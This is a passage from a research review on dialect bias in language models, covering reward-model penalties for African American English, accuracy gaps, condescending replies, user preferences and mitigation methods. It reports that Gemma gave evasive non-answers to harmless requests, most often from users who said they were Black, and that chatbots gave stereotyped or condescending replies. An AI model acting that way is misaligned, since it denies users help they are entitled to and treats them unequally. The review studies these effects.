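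Llama 3 and Mistral had different covert stereotypes before tuning. Llama 3 associated both very good and very bad traits with AAE and neutral ones with SAE, a less uniformly negative pattern than Hofmann and colleagues found for GPT-4. Each model largely kept its original pattern after both were tuned on the same data. If the stereotypes came from the ratings, this tuning should have made the models more alike.

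Preference training changed Llama 3's stereotypes less when the model had first been fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers. The average change in the covert score shrank from 0.175 to 0.053, and in the overt score from −0.365 to −0.032. Barnhart and colleagues describe this as "calcifying" the biases. It could also mean that a model that already gives acceptable answers has less to learn from any preference data.

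They also tried about 75,000 preference examples translated into AAE by GPT-3.5, and the pattern again persisted. But both answers in each pair were in AAE, so the data exposed the model to more AAE without indicating whether people prefer AAE or SAE.

In another run, they tuned Llama 3 with scores from OffsetBias, one of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested. OffsetBias had favoured SAE in both the rule-made and the human-written texts, with effect sizes of 0.68 and 0.25, but the tuning left Llama 3's covert stereotypes largely unchanged. A reward model's penalty for AAE answers and a chatbot's stereotypes about AAE speakers may therefore be largely separate problems.

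One result suggests that tuning can change covert stereotypes. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta tuned far more extensively, showed less difference between good and bad traits, but associated nearly all of them more with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues had adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so heavier tuning might have changed more.

### What raters could have taught

Raters can penalise AAE only if the examples they judge include it. Mire and colleagues found public training data for 13 of their 17 reward models. They sampled up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and used the same software to score how closely the examples resembled AAE. The averages for the 13 models were between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the benchmark's SAE answers (0.06) and far below human-written AAE (0.39).

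A few of the texts could still be in AAE, because the average is not the share of texts in AAE. If 1 per cent were ordinary AAE, they would raise the average by only about 0.003. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with lists suggests that even a few AAE answers could matter if raters almost always rejected them. That would require pairs with one answer in each dialect, which Mire and colleagues did not count. Direct votes against AAE are still unlikely to explain penalties as consistent as the ones they found for rule-made AAE.

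Raters could still have influenced the bias indirectly, by teaching reward models to mark down anything that looks like a spelling mistake, including forms generated by rules, such as *wiff*. So could the people who correct the example answers, such as Meta's reviewers. Either group could have done this without disliking AAE speakers.

### Do AI judges copy people?

Two of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested learned their preferences only from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4 instead of people. Both favoured SAE in the rule-made answers, with effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.93. In the human-written texts, one favoured AAE (−0.49) and the other showed no clear preference. These results fall within the range for the other models, so the penalty evidently doesn't require human votes. GPT-4 may still have passed on something it learned from its own human raters.

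In one test of style, most AI judges chose formatted answers much more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain answers with versions that had headings, bullet points and bold text. Two people saw 30 such pairs and chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, too close to an even split to establish any preference. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Two people are a small sample, but the judges were clearly not just reproducing these readers' preferences.

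An AI judge can be most accurate in one language without favouring answers written in it. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four AI judges on 419 pairs of answers, each in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English, and switching from English to another version reversed 10.7 to 14.4 per cent of their verdicts. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges usually declared a tie, and otherwise they chose Chinese more often than English. A judge could similarly make more mistakes with AAE without preferring SAE, but the comparison may not hold, because judges may treat AAE as faulty English rather than as a separate language.

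Tests with dialects suggest that language models are prejudiced, but they measure how models judge people more than how they judge answers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on labelling tasks that researchers often give to paid workers. Dialect and racialised first names shifted the labels in line with stereotypes, except that models rated applicants with minority names as more hireable when a first name was the only cue. This resembles the difference between overt and covert stereotypes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found a larger gap when models saw both dialects together, as an AI judge does.

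Researchers need to give people and models the same task to find out whether models copy human attitudes. Bui and colleagues compared models' judgments of German dialect speakers with human stereotypes known from earlier research. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) makes the comparison more directly, by giving models the same scales for status, solidarity and fluency that people had used. Few studies have done this, according to the paper. A similar study of preference ratings would ask people and AI judges to choose between SAE and AAE versions of the same answer.

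### How to separate the explanations

A researcher could measure all three influences in one experiment. It would need several thousand questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and AAE speakers to write an AAE version of every answer. In half of the pairs, the correct answer would be in SAE and the incorrect one in AAE, and the other half would be reversed.

Three reward models would then learn from the same pairs but with different votes. The first would get votes that always favour the correct answer, so the votes would contain no information about dialect. The second would get votes from human raters, and the third from an AI judge. Each model would then score new answers in both dialects.

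Suppose the first reward model favours SAE with an effect size of 0.2, the second with 0.5 and the third with 0.6. The 0.2 would come from the base model, because the votes did not favour either dialect. Human raters would have added 0.3 and the AI judge 0.4. If all three models had an effect size of about 0.2, neither the raters nor the judge would be the source of the bias.

Repeating the training with different numbers of preference pairs, as Christian and colleagues did when studying values, would show how quickly fair votes remove a bias inherited from the base model. Comparing versions of the same base model with and without fine-tuning on example answers would isolate the effect of that fine-tuning. The last step would be to tune a chatbot with each reward model to see whether the bias carries over, since Starling's preferences about countries did not carry over to its chatbot.

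This experiment would show how much bias comes from the base model, but not how it got there. To find that out, researchers would have to pretrain two small models on the same text, except that one model's text would also include the AAE that filters usually remove. Yang trained no models, and names controlled experiments of this kind as the next step. If the model trained on more AAE predicted the dialect better but showed the same stereotypes about its speakers, then the scarcity of AAE in training text would not be the cause of those stereotypes.

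## What happens to people who write to a model in a non-standard variety?

Language models make more mistakes on a question in African American English (AAE) than on the same question in Standard American English (SAE). In a 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1 per cent of a set of reasoning problems in SAE and 88.0 per cent in AAE. Speakers of eight other varieties of English also rated ChatGPT's replies as more condescending than speakers of standard American and British English did. But researchers wrote, converted or collected nearly all the messages in these tests, so the results don't measure how often people who use chatbots for their own purposes come to harm.

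### Reasoning problems in two dialects

The clearest measurements use problems with known answers, because nobody has to judge how good a reply is. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, created ReDial, a benchmark Yang later used to test reward models. They took 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning from seven existing tests and hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite them in AAE. The writers edited one another's work to make it sound natural, and people who do not speak AAE checked that no number or condition had been lost.

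On average, 13 models solved 59.7 per cent of the problems in SAE and 52.9 per cent in AAE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except the smaller version of Llama 3. GPT-4o fell from 83.2 to 71.6 per cent, but about four-fifths of that drop came from the planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2 per cent. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its overall drop was only 4.3 points. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task and on how the user asks.

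Some mistakes came from AAE grammar. GPT-4o took *you gon' write a python function*, followed by the function's name, as a general statement instead of an instruction to use that name. Models also misread quantities in phrases such as *half as much as he be runnin'*.

Lin and colleagues also added typos to the SAE problems until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE ones. The larger models still did better on the misspelled SAE than on the AAE. Adding AAE grammar by rule also lowered scores, but by less than the speakers' own rewriting did. Mire and colleagues' reward models showed roughly the opposite pattern. They consistently penalized AAE generated by rule, but results were mixed for AAE that people had written. A model's trouble understanding AAE and a reward model's low score for it may therefore have different causes.

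The speakers also changed turns of phrase. One replaced *encode the answer* with *wrap it up*, which is less precise in any dialect. Such changes could explain some of the gap, and a researcher could check by having AAE speakers solve both versions of each problem.

Yang repeated the test on eight newer models. All of them did worse in AAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points when they could reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models in each study solved when they reasoned first. The drops come from unrounded scores.

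| Model | Study | SAE | AAE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lin and colleagues | 86.8 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | Lin and colleagues | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Lin and colleagues | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yang | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yang | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Yang | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yang | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |

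GPT-5.5's drop of 3.1 points means about 37 more wrong answers in 1,200 problems, or a third more than in SAE. Yang had turned the problems into multiple-choice questions and corrected errors in the original benchmark, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. But Llama 3.1 70B's score dropped by almost the same amount on both versions, so those errors probably did not cause the gap.

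In a further test on nine smaller models, rewriting SAE problems in AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while deleting, swapping or capitalising characters in them lowered it by at most 1.2. The larger drop seems specific to the dialect, but prior exposure could explain some of the gap, since a model that had seen an SAE problem in training could recognise it more easily with typos than after a complete rewrite.

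### "This jacket machine washable?"

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which millions of people can use. They took example questions that Amazon had published and used Ziems and colleagues' rules to convert them into AAE and into Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. To imitate hurried typing, they also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typos. They entered all 720 versions into the app by hand.

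Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to questions in SAE. It was also more likely to ask for clarification or reply that it lacked the information when the question was in Indian or Singaporean English. The rules for Chicano English left many questions identical to the SAE ones, so the audit had little chance of finding a difference there.

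Many of the errors were caused by leaving out *is*, which AAE and Singaporean English allow, as in *This jacket machine washable?* When a question about a particular product included the verb, Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases. Without the verb, it got 25 of 36 wrong, because it searched for other products instead of answering.

These 144 questions appear to be versions of only six originals, so the exact percentages could change a lot with different products. The failure is still easy to understand, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that training Rufus to handle the missing verb could greatly improve its service to these speakers. SAE speakers would probably benefit too, since many drop *is* when they type quickly.

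Harvey and colleagues used realistic shopping questions partly because they distrust the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used to measure stereotypes. The workers who translated those tweets were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and in over 10 per cent of the pairs the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its translation. Swearing could therefore explain some of the models' harsher judgments of AAE writers.

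### Condescending replies

A correct reply can still be insulting. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected everyday messages in standard American and British English, AAE, and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. GPT-3.5 replied, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales.

Speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated the replies to theirs as 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending than replies to the two standard varieties. They also rated the model's comprehension of the message 9 per cent lower. These differences are relative, so a 25 per cent increase would raise an average rating of 2 out of 5, for example, to 2.5.

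AAE followed only part of the pattern. Its speakers found the replies more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties did, but not more stereotyping. Replies to Indian and Jamaican English got the worst ratings for demeaning content. Results for AAE, the dialect researchers have studied most, are therefore a poor guide to how chatbots treat speakers of other varieties.

Speakers of the other eight varieties did, however, rate the replies 10 per cent more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that they may see a reply in a standard variety as a sign of respect. Participants' comments were also mixed. A Jamaican speaker was impressed by how much the model understood, while a Nigerian speaker felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit".

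One weakness of the comparison, which the reasoning tests avoid, is that the messages differed in content across varieties. The standard American and British ones came from Reddit forums about cities, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian ones were personal letters. A chatbot's reply to a letter written to someone's friend may sound odd in any variety. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently.

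Fleisig and colleagues then told the models to match the style of the message. Raters scored GPT-3.5's replies 9 per cent higher for stereotyping and 6 per cent lower for understanding than before. Under the same instruction, GPT-4's replies scored higher than GPT-3.5's for understanding, but also 18 per cent higher for stereotyping. The raters saw GPT-4's replies only in this condition, so the study does not show how GPT-4 replied to people by default.

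Both models are several generations old. Later tests by Harvey and colleagues and by Yang confirm that newer systems still misunderstand some varieties, but the tests measured mistakes, not condescension or stereotyping. Current chatbots' replies could have become less condescending and less stereotyped even if the chatbots are no better at understanding these varieties.

### Dialect and safety training

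Developers also train models to refuse some requests and to be careful about sensitive subjects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) examined whether this caution depends on how a user writes. They asked two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests the user stated that they were Black, white or Singaporean. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singaporean English.

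The researchers report that dialect greatly reduced refusals and led to less filtered answers, but both findings need qualifying. Only Gemma declined any requests, and 98 per cent of the replies that the study counts as refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The table shows the number of evasions in about 2,200 requests of each kind.

| Request | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
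| User states that they are Black | 630 |
| No stated identity, instruction in AAE | 116 |
| No stated identity, instruction in SAE | 95 |
| No stated identity, instruction in Singaporean English | 16 |

Gemma gave fewer evasive replies to requests in AAE than to users who stated their race, but slightly more than to ordinary SAE requests. Singaporean English led to fewer evasive replies than SAE. The paper's totals imply that users who said they were white or Singaporean received another 848 evasive replies between them. Adding a sentence about one's identity therefore made Gemma more evasive for every group, most of all for Black users.

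Haq and Saldías measured filtering with software that estimates, from 0 to 1, how negatively a text portrays its subject. Answers to AAE instructions were 0.006 more negative than answers to SAE ones, and answers to Singaporean English instructions were 0.016 more negative. These differences are very small, and a more negative answer can be better. For example, when a sentence concerned a politician who had gone to prison, the models tended to be vague with users who said they were Black or Singaporean, but mentioned the conviction when the instruction was in dialect.

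Each dialect appeared in a single instruction line, and the Wikipedia sentence was always in SAE. The researchers drafted the instruction lines with AI help and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but one unusual word in a line could have caused the result. The requests were also harmless, so the experiment does not show whether dialect makes a model more likely to help with something dangerous.

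Haq and Saldías built on an experiment by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately, and withheld information more often, when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. A model that mistook AAE for poor English might treat AAE speakers the same way. However, the biographies stated the person's education and English ability outright, so the experiment did not test whether a model would infer them from dialect.

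### Simpler replies to "maybe we could"

Register can affect a reply even when the request is in standard English. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) reports that models write plainer workplace documents when a request contains features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing. These include hedges such as *maybe*, tag questions such as *isn't it?*, adjectives such as *lovely*, and *we* instead of *I*. Many men also write this way and would presumably get the same replies.

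Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each, one with more of these features than the other. In a check of 60 rewritten requests, most human judges agreed that 57 still asked for the same thing as the original. The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

Requests with more of the features generally produced documents with shorter words, a lower reading level and a less formal style. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. The documents did not differ significantly in politeness, or on a standard measure of how confident the writing sounded. Putting a man's or woman's name in the request had almost no effect, according to the trade magazine article *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026).

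Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were simply copying the style of the request, and concluded that copying could not account for the results. They calculated how well features of a request predicted the same features of the reply. The strongest relationship explained 34 per cent of the variation between replies, and most explained far less.

The calculation does not fully support that conclusion. Replies vary for many reasons, including the email's topic, so the style of the request could explain little of the total variation and still cause the whole average difference between the two versions. A better test would compare requests that are equally formal but differ in the features linked to women.

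The wording may also have changed the task slightly. In the paper's example, one request begins "Compose an email" and the other "Let's compose an email together". The model answered the second with a friendly introduction before the draft. If the measurements included such introductions, some of the difference would come from them rather than from the emails themselves.

It is also unclear whether plainer documents harm anyone. Van Koevering told Dunham that an AI judge usually picked the replies to the more direct requests as the more authoritative and competent. Human colleagues might disagree, since readers in Oppenheimer's experiments thought writers who used needlessly long words were less intelligent. Van Koevering also suggested that slang or British spelling might change replies in the same way, but the experiment tested neither.

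### Rewording a request, losing a style

People can avoid some of these problems by changing how they write. An AAE speaker who adds *is* to a question about a jacket will probably get the right answer from Rufus. Lin and colleagues argue that poor performance forces people to switch to SAE to get the full benefit, citing research by Jay Cunningham and others on AAE speakers. Switching takes effort, and users first have to realise that their dialect caused the mistake. When Rufus shows a customer other jackets, nothing on the screen indicates that a missing verb was the reason.

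Writing in a non-standard variety can also cost slightly more money. Companies often charge for model access by the token, and Yang found that AAE tweets needed on average about seven more tokens per hundred words than their SAE translations. This doesn't hold for every non-standard variety, since Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE in a separate set of texts generated by rules.

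Users who let a model write for them may lose some of their own style. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's replies kept 78 per cent of the distinctive features of Standard American English and 72 per cent of those of standard British English, but only 2 to 16 per cent for the other varieties. The replies also moved towards American spelling. Of the messages in Indian English, 59 per cent had British spellings and none had American ones, while of the replies, about 9 per cent had British spellings and 36 per cent American ones.

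Something similar happens when people ask a model to polish their own writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts from several domains. Models kept most of the content but made the texts more alike, reducing the variation in their complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. They also strengthened patterns typical of dominant groups and weakened others. Sourati and colleagues link the spread of these models to a decline in the diversity of people's writing, though other changes over the same period could have contributed.

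Some people want a model to rewrite their text in standard English, for instance in a job application in their second language. Losing features of the writer's own variety matters more when the writer did not ask for the change. A tool that corrects the spelling of a speaker of African American English (AAE) may also remove habitual *be* and so change the meaning.

### Which effects could come from ratings?

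Preference ratings are probably not the main cause of the reasoning mistakes, because developers can train models on such problems with automatic checks instead. Even o1, which OpenAI trained heavily on reasoning, did worse on problems written in African American English. Ratings might contribute indirectly if nearly all the questions used in tuning are in Standard American English, because the model then gets little training in other varieties.

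Condescension is a better candidate, because raters do judge tone, and it can arise even when raters don't dislike the dialect. A rater in Manila may not notice that a cheerful imitation of Jamaican English would irritate a Jamaican, and may even prefer it to a plain reply. If most raters share that preference, the reward model will learn to score the imitation higher, however strongly the few Jamaican raters object.

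Ratings could also explain why Gemma was evasive with people who stated their race. Raters and developers recognise race as a sensitive subject and may have rewarded caution whenever it came up. This would fit Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models trained with human feedback were careful about named racial groups but not about dialect. The simpler replies to hedged requests could come from raters who like a reply to match the tone of the question. But a model could also learn to match tone from pretraining, since people often adapt to each other's style in conversation.

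Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same messages to one model before and after preference tuning, as Ryan and colleagues did for comprehension. A similar test of condescension would need native speakers to rate replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote each reply.

Measuring the harm to users would take a different kind of study. Fleisig and colleagues' participants were real speakers, but they read replies to other people's messages, and Harvey and colleagues typed the questions to Rufus themselves. A company could use its chat records to count how often people who write in AAE have to rephrase a question or give up, and compare that with the rate for people who ask about the same things in SAE.

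## Do speakers want to be answered in their own variety?

Speakers disagree about whether they want to be answered in their own variety. But in two experiments with written chatbot answers, speakers of African American English (AAE) rated answers in AAE lower than answers in Standard American English (SAE). In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 399 AAE speakers chose between an assistant that used AAE and one that used SAE, and 70 per cent chose the one that used SAE. But a language model wrote the AAE in that experiment, and the participants never wrote to the assistant in their own dialect.

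These preferences matter because reward models score SAE answers higher even when the question is in AAE. This is less of a fault if most AAE speakers want SAE answers.

### AAE speakers rate an AAE chatbot

For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) recruited university students who had grown up around AAE and used it often. Twelve of them rated text chatbots on five-point scales. The researchers took 100 conversations written by a language model, 20 from each of five settings, including healthcare, education and customer service. They had Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrite the chatbot's side in light, medium and heavy AAE, which gave nine AAE chatbots to compare with one in SAE.

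The SAE chatbot scored highest on every quality, and its lead was particularly large for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The AAE chatbots' average scores for warmth and trustworthiness were still generally above the midpoint of 3, though the students were closer to neutral about whether they would like a chatbot in that role to speak to them this way. The more AAE a chatbot used, the lower its scores tended to be.

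Exaggeration probably explains the worst ratings. For heavy AAE, the models were told to write speech that outsiders would find hard to understand, and they produced more than three respellings per turn. Finch and colleagues think these respellings made the heavy version offensive. But the students also gave light and medium AAE lower scores than SAE on other qualities, even though they found them about as inoffensive.

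The rewriting also changed more than the dialect. The researchers asked for the voice of a middle-aged African American woman, but students commented that most of the chatbots sounded like a young man. In one conversation, a motel receptionist's *I'm sorry, ma'am* became *Look here, I done checked*. That change in tone might make a guest trust the receptionist less in any dialect.

The experiment didn't test mirroring. The researchers rewrote only the chatbot's side of each conversation, so the students judged a chatbot that used AAE with a stranger who had not.

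The results for speech were different. Eight students rated spoken chatbots, some with an African American voice modelled on a recorded interview. This voice reading SAE text scored highest, above a standard American voice reading the same text. With light AAE, it still beat the standard voice on warmth and similarity to the listener, but with heavy AAE it again did badly. The improvements were modest and the group was very small.

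*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) cites Liao and He's study of therapy chatbots, in which African American participants preferred a chatbot of their own race more strongly than any other racial group did. People may want a chatbot of their own race without wanting it to write in their dialect.

### Would they take its advice?

Basoah and colleagues measured both whether people relied on an assistant and what they thought of it. They recruited 498 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. Each participant watched two short videos and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. The assistant used SAE for one video and AAE for the other. It gave only the opening of an answer, such as *Of course, I think it's* or *Fa sho, I feel like it's*, and the participant chose whether to rely on it. The main analysis covers the 399 people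 who said that one assistant definitely sounded like AAE and the other did not at all.

Participants relied on the SAE assistant 72.0 per cent of the time and the AAE one 68.4 per cent, a difference of about one question in 28. They also trusted the SAE assistant slightly more (effect size 0.19), and found it more satisfying and less frustrating by similarly small amounts. The preference for SAE was much clearer when people had to choose one assistant, though about 120 of the 399 preferred AAE.

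Poorly imitated AAE could explain some of this. GPT-4 translated the phrases, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five online workers identified as AAE. The workers came from all backgrounds, so the check favoured phrases that outsiders recognise as AAE, which may be the most stereotyped ones. When asked about the watch, the assistant began *Yo, I'm kinda sure it be*. Habitual *be* does not fit a watch seen once in a video, so a fluent speaker could have noticed the mistake.

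The participants' comments suggest several reasons for their preferences. The most common remarks about the SAE assistant were that it was easy to understand (15.6 per cent of comments) or suitably formal (11.6 per cent). Only 1.4 per cent called the AAE assistant disrespectful, though others thought it sounded unnatural or like a joke. Almost 9 per cent felt a connection with it, including one person who wrote that its answers "felt more like me talking".

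In a parallel experiment, 406 LGBTQ+ people compared an SAE assistant with one that used queer slang. They were almost evenly split between the two, but felt more social connection with the one that used slang. People evidently don't reject every machine that uses their group's language. Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE may be different because people often learn it at home as children, whereas they usually pick up queer slang later.

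### Light dialect or full dialect?

A chatbot can also use a dialect lightly, with local words and spellings but little of the grammar. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six national varieties of English. Linguists and other native speakers first marked which features people in their country use, and which of those an assistant should use. For some varieties, they ruled out up to 90 per cent of the grammatical features listed in eWAVE. In an Australian answer about a road trip, both the light and full versions had *car parks* and *service stations*, but the full version added *youse* and the filler word *like*.

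Native speakers then compared 100 pairs of answers in each variety and chose the one that better suited an assistant. The table shows their choices as percentages.

| Variety | Preferred light dialect | No preference | Preferred full dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Indian | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| Irish | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Nigerian | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| Philippine | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| Scottish | 74 | 22 | 4 |

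On average, raters preferred light dialect in 81 per cent of pairs and full dialect in 4 per cent. An Irish rater found the full version "too colloquial", while a Nigerian rater praised the light version for its neighbourly tone and local spelling of *organise*.

The instructions may have encouraged this result. In an earlier comparison, Oh and colleagues told raters that users may speak in nonstandard ways but that the model "generally should not", and they report repeating the same procedure here. A rater who followed that instruction would have chosen the light version regardless of personal preference. The raters also had no SAE answer to choose, so they could have preferred light dialect to full dialect and still liked SAE best.

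### Understanding dialect without writing it

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of German dialect speakers that 327 people completed. For voice assistants such as Siri, 71 per cent thought it would be useful if the assistant understood their dialect, but only 48 per cent thought it would be useful if it answered in dialect. For chatbots, the figures were 52 and 34 per cent.

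About half said that their dialect was only for speaking, and some worried that a machine would get their local dialect wrong. Speakers of Low German were keener on chatbots that answer in it. Low German is officially recognised as a regional language and has several proposed spelling systems, so its speakers may find it more natural to read.

The sample was not representative. About a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect, and they favoured written answers in it more than the other respondents did. Support among other speakers may therefore be lower than the survey suggests.

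### Arguments for and against mirroring

De Timmerman and colleagues argue that a model should adapt to AAE without instructions. If AAE speakers have to ask, people these systems already disadvantage must do extra work to get equal treatment. Another argument for mirroring is that users may conclude AAE isn't fit for explanations if assistants explain everything in SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) takes a similar view, describing a model as "correcting" the dialect when it prefers to continue AAE text in SAE.

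The best reply to the case for mirroring is that it helps only if models do it well, and speakers of the variety should judge whether they do. De Timmerman and colleagues had no AAE speakers judge their models' output, while the AAE speakers in both American experiments on text preferred SAE. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, telling models to match the user's style also made their replies more stereotyped.

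Both papers in favour of adapting to AAE also tested how to continue text rather than how to answer a question. De Timmerman and colleagues had models continue other people's conversations. The other paper compared ways of continuing a message, such as one that began *My Fone Kno Me So Well*. A model that finishes this message in SAE changes the writer's voice halfway through, which an assistant replying to it in SAE does not do.

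Other critics consider it mimicry or appropriation when a company's machine uses AAE. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether it is ethical to build models that reflect Black speech, given concern that language models already draw on African American artists' work without credit or payment. Basoah and colleagues suggest that speakers may object because using AAE depends on belonging to a community, which a machine cannot do. One of their participants disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if the programmer "isn't Black".

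Leaving AAE out has drawbacks too. De Timmerman and colleagues report that *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) found that writing tools alienated African American users both when they failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. Developers could pay AAE speakers for their writing and give them a say in how models use it. That would address the complaint about credit, but it wouldn't satisfy people who believe a machine should never use AAE.

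A middle position is that a model should understand dialect but answer in the standard. The German survey gives this some support, because more people saw a use for assistants that understand their dialect than for ones that answer in it. Answering in the standard avoids caricature, and the model doesn't have to guess which group a user belongs to. One participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* feared that AI systems could use signs of race, such as membership of a Black honour society, in dangerous ways. Supporters of mirroring can reply that people in the experiments were choosing between good SAE and poor AAE, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would react to good AAE. A majority preference for SAE also doesn't justify refusing AAE to the 30 per cent who preferred it.

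But speakers' preference for the standard may itself come from stigma. Basoah and colleagues link their participants' remarks about professionalism to a society that treats SAE as a sign of competence. One participant said the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English". Mire and colleagues draw on scholars, including Rosa and Flores, who trace low opinions of AAE to racism, and they leave open how models should respond to AAE speakers until researchers have worked with those speakers' communities. Research on covert prestige suggests that speakers may also value their dialect in ways they do not readily admit.

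But if companies override AAE speakers' preference for SAE because stigma may have caused it, they are deciding for those speakers what they ought to want. Someone writing to a landlord has good reason to want SAE as long as landlords judge people by their dialect. The stigma explanation is also hard to test, because it could account for almost any preference for SAE. Finch and colleagues offer a more testable version, that people are used to technology that uses SAE. If AAE speakers used a well-made AAE assistant for several weeks and still preferred SAE, habit would be a less likely explanation.

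### What a rater would need to know

A rater comparing two answers to an AAE speaker should first check whether each one addresses the question the speaker meant. Someone who asks *Do the office be open late?* wants to know its usual hours, so an answer about tonight alone is wrong whichever dialect it is written in. Raters who do not know AAE would need help to notice this. Oh and colleagues give a similar example from Britain, where a shopping assistant could buy trousers for a customer who asked for *pants* and meant underwear.

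If a user asks for AAE, raters should prefer a good answer in AAE to one in SAE, which doesn't follow the request. Without such a request, switching to AAE may rest on a wrong guess about the user or produce a caricature. On present evidence, a clear SAE answer is a reasonable default, but raters should not treat natural AAE as an error.

A guideline should separate text the assistant addresses to the user from text the user will send to someone else. When an AAE speaker wants help finishing a message to a cousin, the message will go out under the speaker's name, and changing its dialect could make it sound false. When the same person wants help with a job application, they will probably expect SAE unless they say otherwise.

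Basoah and colleagues recommend that assistants switch between dialect and formal language in their own replies as the situation requires, though they tested only factual questions. Dialect might be welcome in a chat about last night's game but not in advice about a prescription. A reward model can learn such differences only if the ratings include both kinds of request. If it learns a general bonus for SAE instead, it will favour SAE even where dialect fits better, as in a message to a cousin.

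## What reduces dialect bias, and by how much?

The largest measured improvement comes from *steering*, which adjusts a language model's internal activity while it runs. In a July 2026 study, six models chose between African American English (AAE) and Standard American English endings for messages that began in AAE. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, fine-tuning by 6 to 12, and prompting by 2 to 10. The study tested how models continue a text, not how they score answers or judge a writer. Researchers have also developed corrections for reward models, but mostly for features such as length and jargon, so their effect on dialect bias is uncertain.

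### Changing the ratings

The simplest change is to tell raters which dialect they are reading. This made workers more lenient towards AAE tweets in Sap and colleagues' experiment, but it could backfire with raters who dislike a machine using AAE. A short note on the grammar, such as habitual *be*, might be safer.

A company can also recruit speakers of the dialect as raters. Oh and colleagues had native speakers of six varieties of English compare chatbot answers, so collecting such ratings is practical. But a few speakers in a large pool would change little. Suppose speakers make up a tenth of the pool and choose the SAE answer 50 per cent of the time, while other raters choose it 60 per cent of the time. The pooled figure is then 59 per cent. With the penalty weight *k* at 0.1, an ideally tuned model that started with an even split would use SAE 97 per cent of the time instead of 98. Speakers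 would have more influence if the company sent them the questions written in their own dialect.

Raters could also score content and wording separately, so that developers could train on correctness alone where wording hardly matters. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset has separate human scores for the correctness, coherence and verbosity of chatbot answers, though not for dialect. But wording may still affect how raters score content, since assertive wording made Hosking and colleagues' workers miss factual errors.

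### Subtracting the effect of style

Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote between answers from two unnamed language models. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a "style control" for its rankings. They estimated how much length, headings, lists and bold text affected the votes, and adjusted the rankings for those effects.

The same method for dialect would fit this formula to the votes:

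P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(content(A) − content(B) + *s* × (style(A) − style(B)))))

As before, style is 1 for SAE and 0 for AAE. The developer estimates the bonus *s*, then drops it and keeps the content scores. This works only if the votes include pairs with one answer in each dialect.

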